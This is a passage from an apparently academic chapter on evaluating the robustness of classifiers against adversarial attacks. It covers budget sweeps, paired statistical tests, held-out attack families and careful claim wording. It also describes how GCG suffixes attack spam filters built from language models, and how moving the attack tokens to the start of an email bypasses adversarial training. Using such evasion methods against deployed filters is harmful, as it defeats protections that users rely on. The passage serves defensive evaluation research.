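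A defence can also move five places in the ranking with only a small change in accuracy. At the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 defences had accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8% under AutoAttack, so a change of less than two points could move one of them past the other four.

Some reversals are much larger. At the same budget, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks classified 70.3% of the images correctly under the 12,000-query attack, compared with 58.9% for one trained against three norms. The second network was more accurate at larger budgets, and its index was slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%. The first would still be the better choice if attackers were known to stay below a budget of 0.5.

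Scionis and colleagues suggest using the attack with the fewest queries to reject a new classifier early. If the new classifier's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, more queries can only lower it further. This rule saves computation, but it doesn't prove that the established classifier is more robust, because that classifier's curve is also an upper bound and a stronger attack could bring it below the other. Proving which classifier is more robust at a given budget would require a certified accuracy for the better one that is higher than the other's accuracy under attack.

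### The case for one fixed budget

RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses one budget per norm and data set (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). Its $\ell_\infty$ rankings use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and its $\ell_2$ ranking for CIFAR-10 uses 0.5. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues took these values from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that a perturbation within the budget should not change an image's true label.

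One advantage of a shared budget is that all designers have the same target and know it in advance. Croce and colleagues repeat the criticism that an earlier benchmark tested defences under threat models they were not trained for and with excessively large changes. A shared budget also lets readers compare a new network with more than a hundred older ones without running the older ones.

When papers share a budget, more researchers attack the same network under the same conditions. RobustBench shows the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for each network, so outside researchers can tighten the estimate over time. The defence that keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer, described in the section on attack strength, had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and 30 restarts of its gradient-free attack lowered it to 7.4%.

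Computing time is another reason to test at a single budget, though a weaker one than it used to be. In four examples from Croce and colleagues, running AutoAttack at one budget took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours per network on one graphics processor. Repeating the longer runs at ten budgets could take several days. Minimum-norm attacks have reduced the extra computation needed to test a range of budgets. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries per image at one budget, while their largest collection of attacks produced the whole curve of accuracy against budget with 12,000.

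The objection to a fixed budget is that designers may train for that budget and little else. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks, trained on digits and on clothing, changed slope at about the training budget. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just far enough for the inputs to pass the test. Filter B has a similar curve, since five of its ten messages need exactly three changes to evade it. A ranking at a budget of 2 would put it in a tie for first place and would not show that its accuracy falls by 50 percentage points at a budget of 3.

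The chosen budget may also be wrong. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors recognise AutoAttack's images almost every time. This concern is reasonable if the classifier has such a detector, but the detector is then part of the defence, so the evaluator needs an adaptive attack. AutoAttack doesn't try to hide its changes, so its high detection rate is weak evidence about an attacker who does.

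An evaluator can report accuracy at the standard budget for comparison with published work and still base her recommendation on the curve. If she needs a single number for that recommendation, she should fix the range of budgets and their weights before seeing the test results, and explain how they follow from the threat model.

### Paired comparison on the same inputs

Whichever summary an evaluator uses, the difference between two classifiers may be due to chance. She can reduce this uncertainty by testing both on the same original inputs, attacking each classifier separately, and comparing the results input by input.

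Suppose classifier P is right on 620 of 1,000 attacked images and classifier Q on 590. Treating these as independent samples gives a difference of 3 percentage points with a 95% interval of ±4.3, so Q might be the better one. Now suppose that both are right on 550 of the images. P alone is right on 70 and Q alone on 40. The other 890 images, where they are both right or both wrong, don't affect the difference. If $u$ is the number of images that only P gets right and $v$ the number that only Q gets right, the interval is

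$$\frac{u-v}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{u+v-\frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}.$$

This gives 3 ± 2.0 points, which excludes zero. McNemar's test makes the same comparison by calculating the probability that 110 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 70 to 40, which is about 0.6%.

Pairing helps most when the two classifiers fail on the same images. If P alone were right on 200 images and Q alone on 170, their accuracies would be the same as before, but the interval would widen to ±3.8 points and include zero. The evaluator therefore needs both classifiers' results on every image, not just the two accuracies. In an early version of the RobustBench ranking, the two leading CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 66.56% and 65.87%, a difference of 69 images out of 10,000. The interval for that difference would exclude zero only if there were fewer than about 1,240 images that just one network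 got right, and the published percentages don't give that number.

Croce and colleagues tested every ImageNet network on the same 5,000 images and published a list of those images, which makes paired comparisons possible. They repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds and found that accuracy varied by less than 0.02 percentage points, although that variation doesn't measure sampling error.

The table of spam filters lists the messages in the same order for each filter, so we can pair the results here too. At a budget of 3, C catches 50% of the ten messages and B catches 20%. C catches three messages that B misses, and misses none that B catches. If the filters were equally good, all three would favor the same filter a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Ten messages are therefore far too few to choose between these filters.

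The evaluator can resample the messages, keeping each message's results for all the filters together, and recompute the area or weighted average each time. C's average of 3.0 changes is higher than B's 2.7, but C's would be higher in only about three quarters of the resamples. She can also use the resamples to see how much the crossing point moves. If it ranges from well below the attacker's likely budget to well above it, she needs more test data before she can recommend either filter.

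## Attackers of a kind not used in training

A robustness curve shows how a classifier performs against one simulated attacker at different strengths. Real attackers may differ from the simulated one in more than strength. An unmodelled attacker is one whose aim, knowledge or way of changing inputs the designer did not represent in training or tuning.

### How a real attacker can differ

Suppose a designer has trained and tuned a spam filter against a simulated spammer. He changes up to three words per email, and he works out the changes on a similar filter because he can't see the real one's weights. A real attacker could differ from him in four ways:

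| Difference | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | A spammer changes eight words. | Sweep over budgets |
| Another kind of change | A spammer puts the sales text in an image. | Simulate that change, with its own range of budgets |
| Another aim, or more knowledge | A competitor gets a company's invoices blocked, or a spammer obtains the weights. | Attack legitimate emails, or give the attacker the weights |
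| Adaptation to the defence | A spammer finds misspellings that the filter's spelling corrector gets wrong. | Design an adaptive attack |

A budget sweep tests only for the first difference.

In the 2013 experiments, Torkamani's attacker could alter words but not links, but deleting links can also change how the classifier labels a blog. Suppose a blog's words favour neither side and seven of its eight neighbours are in its own class. If an attacker deletes the links to those seven, the only neighbour left is from the other class, and the classifier will probably give the blog that neighbour's label. The sweep would count this attacker's budget as zero because he changed no words.

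Zhou and Vorobeychik trained the same type of classifier against an attacker who alters links at test time. Finding the most harmful set of links to change is a difficult integer problem, so they relaxed it and used duality, as Torkamani had done for words, to obtain a convex upper bound that the learner can minimise. They report that the defence only slightly reduces accuracy on unaltered data. Raising the training budget for words could not have provided this protection, because no number of word changes has the same effect on the data as deleting a link.

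### When robustness carries over

People often argue that a classifier that withstood the tested attacks will withstand others too. Let $S(x)$ be the set of altered inputs that the simulated attacker could produce from $x$, and $T(x)$ the set that the real attacker can produce. The argument needs five premises:

1. The classifier labelled a certain share of the test inputs correctly under the simulated attack.
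2. For those inputs, $S(x)$ contains no successful change that the attack missed.
3. Everything in $T(x)$ is also in $S(x)$.
4. The real attacker wants the kind of error that the test counted, on the kind of input that the test attacked.
5. The inputs he starts from resemble the test inputs.

If all five hold, the classifier should do at least as well against the real attacker as it did in the test, apart from sampling error. For example, suppose an exhaustive search shows that a filter catches 80% of spam whichever three words the spammer changes. A spammer who can only insert words, up to three, then can't reduce the share caught below 80%. This result doesn't cover a spammer who deletes two words and inserts two.

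The second premise is often the weak one. Write $A(S)$ and $A(T)$ for the true robust accuracy against the two attackers, $A_{\text{cert}}(S)$ for the share of inputs with a certificate, and $A_{\text{att}}(S)$ for accuracy under the simulated attack. If $T(x)$ lies inside $S(x)$ for every input, then

$$A_{\text{cert}}(S) \le A(S) \le A(T), \qquad\text{but}\qquad A(S) \le A_{\text{att}}(S).$$

The share of inputs with a certificate for the tested set is therefore a lower limit on accuracy against the real attacker. Accuracy under the simulated attack can be higher than $A(T)$, so it doesn't provide such a limit. If 40% of inputs have a certificate and 55% are classified correctly under the simulated attack, the evaluator can guarantee at least 40% accuracy against the real attacker.

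The second premise also determines how much adaptation matters. An attacker who studies the defence but stays inside $S(x)$ gains nothing by adapting if the evaluator has found or bounded the worst case there. If the simulated attack was too weak, the attacker may find changes it missed.

When the third premise fails, the test doesn't guarantee anything about the new attacker. The classifier may still withstand the attack, but the evaluator has to run an experiment to find out.

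### How little one norm covers of another

For changes measured by norms, the evaluator can check the third premise by calculation. For any change $\delta$ to an input with $d$ values,

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$ colour values. Suppose a certificate covers every change with an $\ell_\infty$ size of up to 8/255, or 0.031. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget can use all of it on a single colour value, so the certificate covers that attacker only if the budget is at most 0.031. The usual $\ell_2$ test budget is 0.5, which is 16 times as large.

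An $\ell_2$ certificate would also have to be large to cover the whole $\ell_\infty$ set. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ size of $0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072} = 1.74$, so the certificate must reach a radius of 1.74, about three and a half times the usual $\ell_2$ budget.

Many $\ell_2$ changes of size 0.5 lie inside the $\ell_\infty$ set. Such a change alters each value by only 2.3/255 when spread evenly over the whole image. An evenly spread change falls outside the set only if it covers fewer than 255 of the 3,072 values. This overlap may help explain why robustness often carries over further than the guarantee does. For instance, one network that Scionis and colleagues tested had been trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and kept 70.3% accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

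Norms barely cover some kinds of change. If an attacker shifts a picture of a black-and-white fence by one pixel, a person would barely notice, but many pixel values change from one extreme to the other, so the new picture is far from the old one in every norm.

### Conflicts between kinds of robustness

Sometimes no classifier can withstand two kinds of attacker at once. Tramèr and Boneh proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) for a simple artificial task with classes $+1$ and $-1$. One strong feature equals the label most of the time. The other $d$ features are weak, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $+\eta$ or $-\eta$, depending on the class.

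One weak feature with $\eta = 0.02$ is almost useless, but the sum of 10,000 such features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100 for the positive class. The sign of the sum therefore gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.04 can lower every weak feature by that amount, which moves the mean of their sum from 200 to −200, but he can't reverse the strong feature. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 2 can change the strong feature from 1 to −1, but using that budget on the weak features would shift their sum by only 2. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore withstands the $\ell_\infty$ attacker, and one that uses the sum withstands the $\ell_1$ attacker.

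No classifier withstands both attacks. After the $\ell_\infty$ attack, positive examples usually have a strong feature of $+1$, and their weak features average −0.02. Negative examples look exactly the same after the $\ell_1$ attacker reverses their strong feature. The classifier can't tell these two groups apart, so its error rates under the two attacks must average at least 50%. The theorem doesn't show that the same conflict must arise in real data, which are more complicated.

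On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh found a milder conflict. They trained a network against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255, and it classified 71.0% of 1,000 test images correctly under such attacks. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between an $\ell_\infty$ change and an $\ell_1$ change for each image, and to 8.7% when the choice was between an $\ell_\infty$ change and a small rotation and shift.

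Training on both kinds of change fixed most of this. Accuracy against the attacker who could choose between them rose to 61.1% for the two norms and 65.7% for $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations. It would have reached 66.2% and 71.0% if training against a second kind of change had not reduced accuracy.

Even then, the attacker could do better by mixing the two kinds of change, for example by rotating the image half as far and adding half as much noise. Mixing lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, and on handwritten digits from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes lowered it less, from 61.1% to 58.0%, which fits their proof that such mixtures give the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier. An evaluator who tests several kinds of change separately should therefore also try combinations, especially of changes that work in different ways.

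### Twelve attacks on the same networks

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested CIFAR-10 networks against a wider range of attacks. They trained each network against attacks bounded in one norm, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 or an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and then tested it against twelve attacks. Besides attacks bounded in these two norms, the twelve included slightly warping the image, shifting its colours, and adding artificial snow or a striped pattern.

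They also tried adding a penalty to the training loss. Its simplest version adds random noise to each training image and penalises the network if its output scores move. The table shows four of the networks:

| Trained against | Noise penalty | No attack (%) | Attack used in training | Warping | Mean of all 12 | Worst of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | no | 91.1 | 70.0 | 0.8 | 44.3 | 0.1 |
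| $\ell_2$ | yes | 88.3 | 66.7 | 26.2 | 49.2 | 6.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | no | 85.5 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | yes | 78.0 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 8.4 |

In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all twelve attacks. The first network looks moderately robust judging by the mean, but an attacker who can choose among the twelve can make it misclassify almost every image.

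Worst-case accuracy can also be much lower than accuracy under any single attack. The last network's lowest accuracy under a single attack was 26.6%, when the attack pixelated the image. But it classified only 8.4% of images correctly under all twelve attacks, because different attacks fooled it on different images.

The noise penalty improved robustness to attacks absent from training, but for the $\ell_\infty$ network it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7.5 percentage points and accuracy under the attack used in training by 10.4. Versions of the penalty based on an attack instead of random noise mostly preserved accuracy under the training attack, but their worst-case accuracy over the twelve attacks stayed below 6%.

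Dai and colleagues motivate these penalties with a theorem. Apart from a term for sampling error, the difference between a network's average losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of two distances, one for each attack. Each distance is how far the attack can move the network's output scores, averaged over the images. A designer can reduce the first attack's distance during training. She can't measure the second distance if she has never seen that attack, so the theorem gives her a reason to try the penalties but no guarantee about an unforeseen attack.

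### Moving the same attack to another place

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied text classifiers, including spam filters, built from language models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of an email and uses gradients to find better ones. In each round of training, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the filters on a mixture of attacked and unaltered emails.

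With enough rounds, GCG succeeded on fewer than 5% of the emails that a filter had classified correctly before the attack. Howe and his colleagues' tests with other attacks would be easy to misdescribe as one result, so it helps to list them separately:

| Attack on the trained filters | Did the protection carry over? |
|---|---|
| A stronger version of GCG | Yes |
| BEAST, a weaker attack that adds 25 tokens at the end | Yes, at every model size |
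| GCG tokens placed 90% of the way through the email | Mostly for large models, less for small ones |
| GCG tokens placed at the start | Not reliably at any size |

BEAST adds more tokens than GCG, so its options are not a subset of GCG's. The protection still carried over, which shows that robustness can transfer without that inclusion. But moving ten tokens from the end of the email to the start undid much of the protection without raising the attacker's budget. A sweep over the number of tokens at the end would have missed this weakness. Howe and colleagues ran the test with tokens at the start only once per model because it took a lot of compute, so the size of the effect is less certain than for the other attacks.

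Training filters against a weak attack, random tokens, gave little protection against a strong one, GCG. After this training, GCG still succeeded up to about 75% of the time against the smallest filters, down from more than 95%, and larger filters benefited even less.

### Holding out whole families of attacks

To measure this kind of transfer, an evaluator has to keep some attacks out of training and tuning, just as she keeps the test data out. She should group the attacks by the kind of change they make, not by algorithm. The fast gradient sign method and PGD are different algorithms, but with the same norm they search the same set of changes, so she would learn little about a new kind of attacker by training on one and holding out the other.

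A basic design for a spam filter might look like this:

1. Use inserted words for training and misspelt words for tuning.
2. Keep a third family, such as text hidden in the email's formatting, for the final test.
3. Train the candidates, choose among them on the validation data, and freeze the winner.
4. Attack the test data with all three families, each over its own range of budgets, and with combinations of them.
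5. Report clean accuracy, accuracy under each family, and the share of inputs that survive every attack.

The result may depend heavily on which family she held out. She can reduce this by leaving out each family in turn. With six families, she repeats the procedure six times, training and tuning on five families and testing on the sixth. If she then trains a final classifier on all six families, the six results show how well her procedure works against a family missing from training, although they come from slightly different classifiers.

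Six attack families are a small sample, however many images or emails she uses. Even if the families were independent random draws from everything that attackers might try, meeting her standard in all six held-out tests would be compatible with failing it on as many as 39% of families, because $(1-0.39)^6$ is about 0.05. Attackers also try several methods and keep the ones that work, rather than choosing at random.

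#### A benchmark with reserved attacks

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark that tests classifiers with six attacks they advise designers not to train against: an $\ell_1$ attack, elastic warping, fog, snow, a striped pattern called Gabor noise, and changes to the image's compressed JPEG code. Designers may train against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes.

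The budgets of different families have no common unit. A snowfall of strength 2 is neither larger nor smaller than a colour change of 8/255. Kang and colleagues therefore choose six budgets for each attack and compare a network's accuracy with the best accuracy they obtained by training against that same attack:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the network at budget } b_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy at budget } b_k \text{ after training on this attack}}.$$

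Suppose specially trained networks reached accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40% at three budgets. A network that reached 60%, 30% and 0% at the same budgets would score $100 \times (60+30+0)/(80+60+40) = 50$. Using several budgets matters because one of the paper's $\ell_2$-trained networks seemed to withstand small elastic warps but failed against larger ones.

They trained networks on photographs from 100 classes. For networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, the scores were:

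| Training budget | No attack (%) | Score on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | Mean score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Raising the training budget from 8 to 16 improved the score on $\ell_\infty$ attacks but lowered the mean score on the other attacks. An evaluator who tested only $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have missed this decline.

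Training against $\ell_2$ changes gave a higher mean, with a best score of 50.7. Training against both norms took twice as much computation and raised the best score only to 50.9. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with rotations, adding a second family helped greatly, but the test attacker used that same family. Adding a family to training may do little against families still missing from it.

#### How a held-out family stops being unforeseen

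If a designer picks a training budget of 4 because it has the highest mean on the six held-out attacks in the table above, she has tuned on those attacks. Her choice may be a good one, but the score of 42.3 no longer measures how well the network would do against attacks that played no part in its design. She would need a seventh family of attacks to measure that.

A designer can fit a network to an attack without training on it. Dai and colleagues tested an attack-based version of their penalty at different strengths. In separate experiments with $\ell_2$ training, accuracy under warping was 17.4% with a strength of 0.5 and 48.2% with a strength of 1. A designer who chose the strength by comparing those two figures would have fitted the network to warping, even though it never trained on a warped image. Dai and colleagues chose the number of training epochs using only the attacks that the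 defender was supposed to know about, and other settings should be chosen the same way.

Published benchmarks lose their value in a similar way. Snow was one of the attacks reserved for testing in 2019, but in one of the 2025 experiments the researchers trained networks against it. That was a reasonable way to study how networks learn new attacks, but snow was no longer unforeseen for those networks. Designers who have read which defences do well against snow may also favour those defences without running any tests themselves. An evaluator can avoid some of this by asking a separate team to choose the final attack family and keep it secret until the classifier is frozen.

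Repairing a weakness found in the final test can undo earlier protection. Dai and colleagues took a network trained against $\ell_2$ changes and trained it for ten more epochs on warped images alone. Accuracy under warping rose from 2.1% to 54.5%, but accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. When they used their attack-based penalty in both stages, accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. After any repair, the evaluator should repeat the tests for every attack family and find a new family for the final test.

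#### A study without held-out attacks

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested fifteen models that detect intrusions in network traffic. She used eight attack algorithms to alter records of malicious traffic so that a neural network would label them normal, then tried the altered records on the fifteen models. On average, 56% of the altered records evaded detection before adversarial training and 25% did afterward.

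The paper describes this as a reduction of 44.46%, but a fall from 56% to 25% is a reduction of about 55%. The published figure is probably the share of successful attacks that remained, since 25 is about 45% of 56. The improvement also varied by attack. After adversarial training, 5% of the records altered with PGD got past the models, compared with 39% for one optimisation attack and 44% for ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries.

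These results don't measure robustness to new attacks, because the same eight algorithms produced the altered records for both training and testing. Altered records also had their own class in training, so the models could learn to recognise traces of the algorithms instead of the intrusions. The data do contain such traces, since a separate classifier identified with 97% accuracy which of the eight algorithms had produced a record.

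The best system in the study, an ensemble of adversarially trained models, let through an average of 3% of the altered records. It stopped all of those from seven algorithms and 73% of those from ZOO. But Alatawi prepared the records against the original neural network, not the ensemble, and cautions that the results apply only to this setting and these attacks. Leaving one family of algorithms out of training at a time would show how much of the protection carries over to attacks not used in training. An adaptive attack on the ensemble would test whether it withstands an attacker who knows how it works.

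### The case for broad training

A designer might reply that she doesn't need to foresee every attack, because a classifier trained on varied enough data, or against a broad enough set of changes, may learn features that few attackers can disturb.

Some evidence for this comes from Kang and colleagues' comparison of networks trained without adversarial attacks. Training a large network on about a billion images raised its mean score on the six held-out attacks from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix, which mixes several random alterations of each training image, raised a smaller network's score from 13.2 to 23.2. Neither method lowered accuracy on unaltered images, whereas the $\ell_2$ training that reached 50.7 lowered it by about ten percentage points.

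The gains did not extend to every attack. Both networks scored only about 2 out of 100 against the JPEG attack, almost exactly the same as before, so an attacker who could choose among the six would use that one. The gains were also small compared with those from $\ell_2$ training, although the networks in that comparison were trained on different sets of photographs.

Larger models may also withstand a wider range of attacks, though still a limited one. Among the spam filters trained against GCG, larger models were more robust when the attack tokens moved to a nearby position, but no model was reliably robust when they moved to the start.

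Perceptual distances can also cover many attacks at once. In 2021, Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi proposed training against all changes that are small under a distance that compares how two images affect the inner layers of a neural network. Such a distance can count a slight warp, a faint colour shift and a little noise as equally small, which no ordinary norm does. The inclusion premise is then more plausible, because a single set contains several families of change.

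The premise still fails for an attacker who doesn't mind if people notice the change. An attacker who sticks a bright label on a traffic sign makes a large perceptual change and can still achieve his aim. The evaluator also has to find the worst case inside the perceptual set, which is harder to search than a set defined by a norm. Dai and colleagues describe defences of this type as efficient, because the designer never updates the network, but say that they don't achieve high robustness across attacks.

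Broad training is therefore worth including among the candidates, and it may be the best option when the designer knows little about the attacker. The held-out test is still necessary, because only a test shows which attacks the training failed to cover.

### Wording the claim

The same results can support a careful claim or an exaggerated one. Take the last network in the table of twelve attacks, which Dai and her co-authors trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes with a noise penalty. Someone promoting the method might write:

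> Our training method makes image classifiers robust to unforeseen attacks. It raises accuracy under image warping from 6% to 42% and average accuracy over twelve attacks to 52%.

Both figures are correct, but the first sentence doesn't follow from them. Warping is the attack on which the network improved most, and the average doesn't show that the network classified only 8.4% of images correctly under all twelve attacks. The claim also leaves out the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. It generalizes from one data set and eleven attacks not used in training to all image classifiers and all attacks.

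A justified claim names the attacks, the budgets and the worst case, and says which attacks influenced the design. If the designer chose the strength of the penalty without looking at the other eleven attacks, she could write:

> We trained the network against $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255, with a penalty for sensitivity to random noise. It classifies 78.0% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and at most 40.6% when an attacker may make such changes. We also tested it against eleven other attacks, at one budget each, that we had not used for training or choosing settings. Its accuracy under these ranged from 26.6% to 70.0%, and it classified 8.4% of the images correctly under all twelve attacks. We did not test combinations of attacks or attacks designed against the penalty, and we don't know how the network would perform against other kinds of change.
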